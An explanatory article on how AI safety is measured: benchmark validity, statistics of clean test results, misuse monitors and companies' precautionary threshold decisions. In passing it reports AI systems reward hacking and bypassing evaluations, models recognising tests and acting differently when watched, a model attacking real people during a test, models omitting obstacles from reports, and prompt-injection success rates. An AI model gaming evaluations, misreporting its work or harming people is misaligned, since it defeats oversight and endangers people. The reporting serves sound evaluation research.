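Testers usually send questions through an API, an interface for programmers, while most of the public uses a chat app with its own hidden instructions and filters. For *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues put 401 questions from two safety and bias benchmarks to the same OpenAI model through both the API and the app, three times each, with and without web search. Average accuracy differed by only 2 to 3 percentage points between the app and the API. But the model often answered a question in one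 setting that it had refused in another, and it gave inconsistent answers to up to 21% of questions when the researchers repeated them. Similar averages therefore don't show that a safeguard works in both the app and the API.

### Safetywashing

A model can also do better on a safety benchmark simply because it is more capable. In 2024 Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues examined how common this was in *Safetywashing*. They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard capability benchmarks and combined them into a single capability score for each model:

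*C*ᵢ = *w*₁*z*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*z*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*ₖ*z*ᵢₖ,

where *z*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s standardised result on benchmark *j*. A statistical method called principal component analysis chooses the weights *w* so that the combined score captures as much as possible of the variation between models. The researchers then correlated this score with the models' results on each safety benchmark. A correlation near 1 means that the safety benchmark ranks models in almost the same order as the capability tests.

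The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and was also high for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. It was low for several tests of bias and of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as more dangerous. The title refers to the risk that companies will present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

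A safety benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate strongly with capability. If more capable models really repeat fewer falsehoods, their users benefit. But a company could then improve its safety score by training a larger model, without doing any work on safety, and the score would add little to the results of capability tests.

Later findings are mixed. The 2026 comparison of 56 benchmarks also found a bias test that ranked models much as reasoning tests do. But some newer tests of conduct seem to depend less on capability. The startup Gray Swan measured reward hacking, the kind of cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7. Gemini and Grok had higher rates than freely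 downloadable models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot, which is hard to explain by general capability alone.

### Known risks and pass rates

Benchmarks also share gaps in coverage. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, the January 2026 review of 210 benchmarks, found that 170 of them (81%) test only for risks that researchers already understood, using prompts fixed in advance. Another 33 test for new forms of familiar problems. Five cover known weaknesses of machine learning that safety tests usually ignore, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data, and only two test for entirely unforeseen behaviour. Only 72 of the 210 state which risks they leave out.

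Most of the benchmarks (79%) reduce safety to a pass or fail rate, so an insult and a working recipe for a nerve agent can each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish between degrees of harm, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale.

A failure rate also doesn't show how often people make the request in question. The review proposes a correction:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real messages that make such a request.

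It applies this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, using request rates from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column below is recalculated from the formula because the published results for violence and sexual content contain arithmetic errors.

| Type of request | Refusal rate in the test | Share of real messages | Requests not refused, per 100,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
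| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The refusal rates all look fairly high, but the estimated frequencies differ by a factor of about 800. These estimates are still rough, because they assume that the model refuses real requests as often as test prompts. They also count every refusal as correct, which would again reward a model for turning away someone in crisis. And they leave out severity, though one bad answer to a suicidal person may do more harm than hundreds of sexual answers.

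### The strength of safeguards

A company can make a model safer to offer by adding filters and monitors, which it usually measures by how much misuse they catch and how often they flag harmless use. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation right after replying. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

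The 78% treats the stronger classifier's labels as correct, so it doesn't count any harm that both systems miss. Harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones, so wrongly flagging even 1% of them can produce more false flags than correct ones. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, the method would correctly flag 780 out of a million conversations and wrongly flag 9,990, so only about 7% of its flags would be right. Claude also gives each conversation a priority score, which lets human reviewers start with the most serious cases. Since June, the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, which is better evidence of its value than agreement with another classifier.

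The number of requests a filter blocks is a poor measure of safety for the same reason the refusal rate is. Help Net Security reports that in early testing, Claude Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than its predecessor. The filters could have become weaker, or they could have made fewer mistakes. Anthropic says they are as robust as before, but only tests with harmful requests can support that claim.

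Other tests attack the safeguards directly. Gray Swan tried 15 attacks that hide malicious instructions in material a model reads, such as a web page. UA.News reports a success rate of 94.3% against one Nvidia model and 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This comparison is useful to a business choosing between the two, but 2.3% may not be low enough for a system that strangers can attack repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 2.3% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and attackers can also invent methods that the test did not include.

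### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies instead of models. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies from public documents, news reports and a survey of the companies up to 3 June 2026. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six domains. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, gave grades from A to F in the domains they knew best, and could weight the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains.

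| Company | Overall grade | Score | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | D- | F |

The existential safety domain covers a company's preparations for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic's overall grade is a C+, but its D+ in this domain is two whole grades below its grade for openness. A reader worried about losing control of AI should give more weight to the D+.

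The grades measure what companies disclose as well as what they do. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. A secretive company with excellent safeguards could get a bad grade. Four of the nine companies didn't answer the survey, and answering it is one of the indicators. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. People who oppose such a ban would not consider an endorsement evidence of safety.

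The Index also has the weaknesses of the benchmarks it uses. One of these benchmarks is *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), which combines five existing benchmarks covering violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. It gave outsiders a standard way to compare models when developers were reporting results on whichever tests they chose. But it doesn't test whether an AI agent will break rules during a long task.

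Small changes in grade mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C, but its score of 2.28 was only 0.02 below the 2.3 for a C+. Assuming four experts graded each domain, OpenAI would have kept its C+ if two of them had graded it one step higher in a single domain. The gap between Anthropic's 2.66 and Mistral's 0.33 is far too large to come from such small differences in grading. The Future of Life Institute kept 35 indicators from the previous edition, so readers can also follow particular practices over time, which may be more useful than the overall grade.

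### Test awareness

Behaviour scores are useful only if a model acts in tests much as it does elsewhere. In a result accompanying its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

To see why this weakens a good score, let *q* be the share of test cases in which a model suspects a test, *m*ₛ its rate of misconduct in those cases, and *m*ᵤ its rate in the others. Then

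measured rate = *q* *m*ₛ + (1 − *q*) *m*ᵤ.

If *q* is 96% and the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, the measured rate is 4% of the rate when it doesn't suspect one, so a measured 0.1% would correspond to 2.5%. If the model behaves the same either way, the measured rate needs no correction, but which of these is true can't be determined from the score alone.

The 96% figure does not settle this either, because a model can consider a possibility without acting on it. Anthropic tried to measure how often models do act on it, using tools that read a model's internal states. The blogger cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that these tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in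 which direction, this changed the model's behaviour.

When a model suspects it is being tested, its safety score may be too high or too low. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reasoned about being tested. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. OpenAI's experiments suggest that this is partly because of what a model thinks the test is for. For example, a model might ignore a warning in a test because it thinks the warning is part of a puzzle, but obey the same warning in real use.

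Bad results can still be strong evidence. During an AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends counting misconduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when a model thinks it is in a simulation.

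### Regressions and common harms

*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) compares safety evaluations to laboratory experiments, which can be sound without supporting every claim that people base on them. For example, if a model spots errors that testers planted in a laboratory protocol, that is good evidence that it can spot planted errors, but weaker evidence that it could help someone rescue a failed experiment.

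Safety scores are particularly useful for detecting when a new model does worse than the old one. OpenAI turns known failures into fixed tests and repeats them on each generation of models. Before releasing GPT-6.2, the company found that its two new models resisted jailbreaks less well than before, and it changed which high-risk requests they refuse. The new models were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, according to OpenAI's system card, which thezvi quotes. Such comparisons can be useful even if the absolute rates measured are wrong. In OpenAI's study of warnings, the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use.

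Scores are also more trustworthy for common harms, because testers have real cases to imitate. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published a test of 77 model variants in more than 50,000 simulated conversations with people experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. OpenAI and Anthropic made the simulations more realistic by providing anonymised information about how real users seek such help. Newer models responded much better to people in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as creative writing and role-play about suicide. Developers can work on that specific weakness, which a single refusal rate would have hidden.

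OpenAI uses AI agents to look for failures too rare to appear in ordinary use. The agents search for situations in which a model misbehaves, changing the task after each attempt, and OpenAI turns what they find into new fixed tests. These searches can show that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen, because the agents seek out the situations most likely to cause it.

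## How much should a clean test result reassure?

Suppose testers send an AI model 520 dangerous requests and it refuses every one. This clean result can be strong evidence of safety or almost none, depending on how rare the feared failure is and how likely a dangerous model is to pass the same test.

### The rule of three

If a model answers each request harmfully with probability *p*, and the requests are independent of one another, it passes all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, the highest failure rate compatible with a clean result is the one at which a model would pass only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives, for small *p*,

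*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a test produces no harmful answers, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of answers. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 520 clean answers, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or one harmful answer in 174 requests. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean answers.

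The rule is well known in medicine. When surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues used it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to remind them that a complication they had not yet seen could still happen.

The upper bound on a risk can be well above the best estimate of it, and the two are easy to confuse. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a medical imaging dye that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors give a new dye to 167 patients and none reacts. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new dye's risk, twelve times the old dye's rate. This is no reason to think the new dye is worse, because 167 patients given the old dye would also all escape a reaction about 78% of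 the time. Assuming beforehand that the new dye was probably about as risky as the old, Winkler and colleagues put its risk after the 167 patients at about 0.02%. Someone who treats 0.6% as the failure rate of a model that passed 520 prompts may likewise be raising a false alarm.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

To combine a test result with what people already had reason to believe, statisticians use Bayes' rule:

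odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 10% probability means odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the test result if the danger exists, divided by the probability of the same result if it doesn't. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds that the danger exists, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

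Someone who has lost their keys might think there is a 50% chance that the keys are in the kitchen. A search of the kitchen would miss the keys 20% of the time if they were there, and would find nothing if they were not. The likelihood ratio of an unsuccessful search is therefore 0.2, so the odds that the keys are in the kitchen fall from 1:1 to 1:5, a probability of about 17%. A quick glance that would miss the keys 90% of the time lowers the probability only to 47%.

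Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to safety tests. Let *p*ᵤ be an unacceptable rate of harmful answers and *p*ₛ an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is then

[(1 − *p*ᵤ)/(1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ.

If a failure rate of 0.1% is unacceptable and 0.05% is acceptable, a model with the worse rate would pass a 520-prompt test with no failures 59% of the time, and a model with the better rate would pass 77% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 59/77, or about 0.77. After a pass, someone who had thought there was a 10% chance that the model was the worse kind should lower that to 7.9%.

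Kaur compares rates that differ by half because safety reports most often claim a 50% improvement. If the alternative were a model that never gives harmful answers, the likelihood ratio would be 0.59 and the probability would fall from 10% to 6.2%, still a modest change. The rarity of the harm matters much more. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same 520 clean answers have a likelihood ratio of 0.07 and lower the probability to 0.8%.

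### One failure against a clean sheet

The table applies Kaur's formulas to a test of 520 prompts. In each row, the acceptable rate is half the unacceptable one, and the probability that the model has the unacceptable rate is 10% before the test.

| Unacceptable rate | Harmful answers expected at that rate | Probability after no harmful answers | Probability after one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
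| 0.2% | 1.04 | 6.2% | 11.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.52 | 7.9% | 14.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 9.8% | 17.8% |

When a harm is rare, a clean test result is weak evidence of safety, because even the worse model would usually pass. A single harmful answer is stronger evidence of danger, since the worse model is about twice as likely to produce one. If 0.01% of answers are harmful, seeing one almost doubles the odds that the model is dangerous, while a clean result lowers those odds by less than 3%.

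For a common harm, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. At a rate of 1%, the worse model should give about five harmful answers to 520 prompts, so a clean result would be surprising. Even a single harmful answer would be evidence of safety, because either model would be expected to give more. With 520 prompts, a clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence when the unacceptable rate is about 0.13%. With ten times as many prompts, that rate falls to a tenth.

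The discussion so far concerns how often a model does harm. If the question is whether it can do something at all, such as write a working recipe for a nerve agent, one reproducible failure is nearly enough to show that it can, whatever the other 519 answers were. As Barnett and Thiergart argue, a clean result cannot show that the model lacks the ability, because it only puts an upper bound on the failure rate under the conditions of the test.

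### Where larger tests stop helping

Testers can use Kaur's formula to work out beforehand how many clean answers they need. Each column of this table shows an unacceptable rate, again compared with a rate half as high.

| Effect on the odds of danger | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut to a half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cut to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
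| Cut to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The reduction needed depends on the starting odds and on how bad each of the two mistakes would be. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing a dangerous model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one would need the reduction in the bottom row.

Kaur then asks what happens if testers can afford only a limited number of independent trials. If *N* is the most they can run, *r* is the acceptable rate divided by the unacceptable one, and *τ* is the likelihood ratio they want, the boundary lies at a rate of about

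−ln *τ* / (*N*(1 − *r*)).

Kaur proves that a feasible number of clean answers is enough for harms more common than this boundary, but that no feasible number is enough for rarer harms, however varied the prompts. Suppose testers can run 100,000 trials and want to distinguish one rate of harmful answers from another half as high. If they only need clean results to halve the odds of the higher rate, the boundary is about 1.4 harmful answers per 100,000. If they need to cut those odds to a tenth, it rises to 4.6 per 100,000.

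The assumed limit of 100,000 trials is plausible, given that OpenAI replayed about 54,000 coding tasks to compare GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor. If a company could run a million independent trials, the boundary would be ten times lower. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, lies below the boundary, because nobody has good measurements of those rates. But rates that low can matter, since a model with a rate of 1.4 per 100,000 would give about 14 harmful answers to a million requests of the relevant kind.

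Testers can learn more about rare harms if they record more than passes and failures. If they also count borderline answers, they are measuring a more common event, which may be frequent enough to appear in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each request was to produce a harmful response, even when the model usually behaved well. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of requests, which let the researchers forecast behaviour across up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. Such a forecast can warn of a failure that the test was too small to reveal, but it depends on the trend continuing.

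Kaur also audited eight test suites, which have between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven of them are large enough that a model with a 1% failure rate would get a clean result less than 5% of the time. For a model with a 0.1% failure rate, a suite would need 2,995 prompts to make a clean result that unlikely, and none of the eight has that many. Such a model would get a clean result on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, 59% of the time.

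The suites are worse at comparing models. If one model failed on 1% of prompts and another on 0.5%, AdvBench would detect the difference only 23% of the time, and the largest suite 59% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

These results concern only the size of the tests, and they depend on failure rates that Kaur assumed. XSTest contributes 250 harmless prompts that test for excessive refusals, and SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. More prompts of either kind would not show how often a model helps with dangerous requests.

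### When trials are not independent

People who write benchmarks often produce many prompts from a few templates, and a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the others. A common correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between answers to prompts from the same template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones. By the rule of three, the failure rate could then be as high as about 2%, not 0.6%. The correction is rough, but positive correlation always makes a clean result less reassuring.

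Testers also have to decide what counts as one trial. In 2023 Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. Kaur points out that users receive responses, so the number of harmful responses is more relevant than the number of prompts that produced one.

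An AI agent may also get many attempts at a task, and how much a clean record on single attempts should reassure then depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment that split a research task into four stages. Testers started two Gemini models at each stage ten times, and each model failed all 40 of its runs. If every failure sends an agent back to the beginning, this record supports 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of finishing the whole task within 169 attempts at individual stages. If the agent keeps its progress, the record supports the same conclusion for only 10 attempts. Both figures assume that an agent in real use is never more likely to succeed at a stage than it was in the test, which would be false if it learned from its failures.

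### When tests differ from real use

A clean result puts an upper limit on our estimate of the failure rate only for requests like those in the test. If a model gives harmful answers only in Welsh and every test prompt is in English, even a million clean answers would not show how often it fails in Welsh. Anyone who applies the result to real use has to argue that the test prompts resemble real requests.

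Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. By two measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. This only partly counts against the benchmarks, because they imitate attacks and most real messages are harmless. The benchmark prompts might still closely resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

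### A shared blind spot

The most serious failure of independence between tests occurs when one cause lets a dangerous model pass them all. The model might recognise tests and behave well in them, or the scoring program might miss the kind of harm the model does.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a dangerous model has such a blind spot in its favour. Otherwise it gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts, while a safe model never does. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is then

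0.3 + 0.7 × 0.99ⁿ.

More prompts shrink the second term towards zero but have no effect on the 0.3. The table starts from a 10% probability of danger.

| Clean answers | Probability of danger without a blind spot | Probability with a 30% chance of one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| 520 | 0.06% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 3.2% |

Multiplying odds of 1 to 9 by 0.3 gives odds of 1 to 30, a probability of about 3%, and more prompts cannot lower it. This result depends heavily on the 30% chance of a blind spot, which is a guess. If that chance were 1%, the probability of danger could fall to about 0.1%. A company that relies on a very long clean record therefore needs a good argument that a shared blind spot is unlikely.

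A perfect record can even be a bad sign. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) calculates what happens when many witnesses all pick the same suspect from a police line-up. Witnesses are unreliable, so at first each one who agrees makes guilt more likely. But a long unanimous run suggests that the line-up was biased. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the probability of guilt starts at 50%, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise it to 95%.

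The same can happen in AI testing if even an acceptable model is expected to fail occasionally. Suppose that in the example above, a safe model gives a harmful answer to 0.5% of prompts and the test has no blind spot that hides these failures. The safe model would pass all 520 prompts only 7% of the time, compared with 30% for the dangerous model. A clean result would then raise the probability of danger from 10% to about 31%. Testers who expected a few failures but see a perfect score should check the scoring and read the answers before relying on the result.

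In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a study of software for nuclear power plants, Salako and Zhao (2022) calculated the least confidence an assessor could justify after a run of tests without failures. When the assessor had some doubt that the tests were independent, this minimum rose at first with more testing but eventually fell, because a long run without failures could mean that the tests were too easy or that failures had gone unnoticed. When the assessor also thought the software might be free of faults, the minimum did not fall, but it had a ceiling. For an assessor who is 70% confident that there are no faults and gives a 10% chance to positively correlated results, their formula puts the ceiling at about 87.5%. These are worst cases, so an assessor with more evidence about the tests could justify more confidence.

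### Different kinds of evidence

Adding a second test with a different blind spot can lower the probability of danger further than lengthening the first test can. Suppose long versions of two tests each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous model, for unrelated reasons. If a model passes both, the likelihood ratio is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the probability that it is dangerous falls from 10% to about 1%. If a dangerous model that passes the first test has a 60% chance of also passing the second, the ratio is 0.18 and the probability falls only to about 2%.

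Dung and Mai (2025) make a similar calculation for safeguards in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent. If they always failed together, ten would be no better than one. Dung and Mai compared seven ways of making AI systems safe and tentatively concluded that many shared weaknesses.

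In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier found that two sources with completely separate weaknesses always supported a hypothesis more strongly than two that shared a weakness. But testing different consequences of the hypothesis did not always help more than testing the same one twice, and they call the general preference for variety an "exception-prone rule of thumb". For AI safety, it is therefore important to have sources of evidence that could be wrong in different ways. Monitoring real use, for example, avoids unrealistic prompts, though the monitor may miss harm that it was not built to recognise.

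A skilled attempt to break a model's safeguards can also provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. In an illustration from Kaur, a team would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio of dangerous to safe is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, which is as strong as the evidence from roughly 4,400 clean answers when the unacceptable rate is 0.1%. If the team would instead succeed against 85% of safe models, the ratio after a failure is 0.67, which is much weaker evidence of safety. The whole attempt counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred messages, because the team chooses each message based on the last reply.

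Testers can estimate how often a team would catch a dangerous model by giving the team models already known to be dangerous. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the success rate. If they ran several kinds of test on the same dangerous models, they could also see whether the tests tended to miss the same ones. These results would apply to an unknown model only if it behaved in tests much as the known ones do, and a model that is better at recognising tests might not.

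## How do AI companies decide when their tests cannot settle the question?

Anthropic and OpenAI have published policies committing them to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a capability threshold, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Test results often leave it unclear whether a model has reached the threshold. The company's decision then depends on whether its policy requires proof of danger before safeguards are added or proof of safety before they can be left out.

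### The burden of proof

Suppose testers are confident that a model's capability lies between *L* and *U*, and the threshold is *T*. A company that demands proof of danger adds safeguards only if *L* > *T*, while one that demands proof of safety adds them unless *U* < *T*. The two policies differ only when the threshold falls inside the range. In that case, the first company adds no safeguards, while the second treats the model as having crossed the threshold, which is called precautionary classification. Given METR's interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and a threshold of 24 hours, only a company that demanded proof of safety would have added safeguards.

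Poor tests widen the range of estimates of what a model can do. If no test can set an upper limit on that range, a company that demands proof of safety has to treat every new model as dangerous, including the harmless ones, while a company that demands proof of danger can carry on. The worse the second company's tests are, the less likely it is to find a reason to stop.

In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to strengthen its protections if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it.

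### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

Until May 2025 Anthropic released all its models under protections called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2). It trained the models to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and guarded against opportunistic theft of their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The next level, ASL-3, requires defences against sophisticated non-state attackers. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 although it had not determined whether the model needed that level of protection.

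The company could do this because it had started early. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require the stronger protections, but the company believed that future models were increasingly likely to. It therefore began work on the protections before it had any test results for Opus 4.

Some critics thought the decision gave Anthropic too much discretion. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accused the company of changing an earlier promise. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had technically kept the promise, because it had only treated Opus 4 as if it had reached the threshold. The distinction matters if a company has other duties that apply only once a model has definitely reached the threshold.

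In July 2025 OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT Agent, a system that can browse the web and use software on a person's behalf. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines High capability in biology as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this but would treat it as High anyway, the first time it had done so.

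Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* lists the indirect evidence OpenAI had. On a benchmark called World-Class Biology, the agent answered four out of ten questions correctly, compared with 1.5 for an earlier model, o3. It also avoided a common error on a test about acquiring pathogens, but on other benchmarks it did about as well as o3. Outside experts thought it could give users substantial help.

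None of this came close to settling the question. If the ten questions are a random sample of possible ones, a score of four is compatible with a long-run success rate from 12% to 74%, so the lead over o3 could be chance. The experts' opinions did not quite match the threshold either, because the threshold concerns novices and the experts saw the most potential for people with laboratory experience.

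The blogger ailabwatch emphasised in *ChatGPT Agent* how similar the agent's test results were to those of earlier models. If the agent and o3 really were equally capable, OpenAI either raised a false alarm about the agent or had released o3 with too few safeguards, and the test results cannot show which.

OpenAI made the agent refuse requests that might help someone produce a biological weapon and set up systems to send suspicious requests to experts for review. Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that releasing the model without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). *Risky Business*, published by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended the decision as an example for other developers. OpenAI later classified GPT-5's reasoning model in the same way, again without definitive evidence.

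Outsiders could see what OpenAI had decided but not how well it had carried out the decision. The same *ChatGPT Agent* post called OpenAI's security standard vague and said nobody outside the company could disprove a claim to have met it. Transformer approved of the precautions but objected that the public depended on the goodwill of AI companies. A week earlier, xAI had released Grok 4 with no safety information, and testers then found that it would give detailed instructions for making nerve agents.

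Both companies gave up fairly little by being cautious. Anthropic and OpenAI still released their products, and the new safeguards mostly affected people who asked about dangerous subjects. If the danger was not there, the companies spent money on safeguards they did not need, and the filters blocked harmless questions from some biologists. Neither case shows what a company would do if caution meant not selling a model.

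### When every model passes the test

A test that is easier than the dangerous task can put an upper limit on a model's capability. A model that cannot do an afternoon's programming, even with good elicitation, is very unlikely to be able to replace a researcher. Passing the test does not show that a model can replace a researcher, because many models that pass cannot.

Suppose models that could replace a researcher pass such a test 95% of the time, and other models pass it 10% of the time. A failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.9, or about 0.06, which is strong evidence that the model is below the threshold. Now suppose that a few years later, models that cannot replace a researcher also pass 95% of the time. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged. Researchers call a test like this saturated.

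Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the system card at length. One threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests for it. In one test, it made a piece of software run 427 times as fast, and Anthropic had set 300 times as the equivalent of 40 hours of expert work. It solved about 21 of the 45 problems in the hard part of a programming benchmark, just short of Anthropic's 50% limit.

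Anthropic's automated biology benchmarks also could no longer rule out that the model could give substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, which was the company's next threshold. In a trial of creative biology, people with access to the model did about twice as well as those without, but experts did not broadly agree that any single plan was likely to succeed.

Thezvi objected that Anthropic discounted high scores as well. The company had designed some tests to show that a model had crossed a threshold, but when a model passed them, Anthropic could still conclude that it had not. One reasonable defence is that a test designed years earlier may turn out to be easier than its designers expected. But if a low score counts as evidence of safety and a high score does not count as evidence of danger, the test can only be used to clear a model.

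### A survey of sixteen people

Anthropic's automated tests were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The company asked them whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the model's tools and supporting software. At first, 11 people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

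Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of a different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported the final result as 0 of 16 and concluded that Opus 4.6 had not met the threshold, but also described the model as in a "gray zone".

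METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* identifies several problems with the survey. One was that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher, the result would still have been 0 of 16. METR recommended adding an option for probabilities below 1%, or letting people give any percentage.

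The survey's framing may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told staff in the introduction that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the next safety level, and in the key table it asked about capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic followed up only on answers that suggested danger, so the follow-up could reduce the number of warnings but not increase it. METR had no reason to think the company had pressed people hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. It also learned that one of the five had not directly answered the question after the follow-up, so the correct result was 15 people below 50% and one without an answer.

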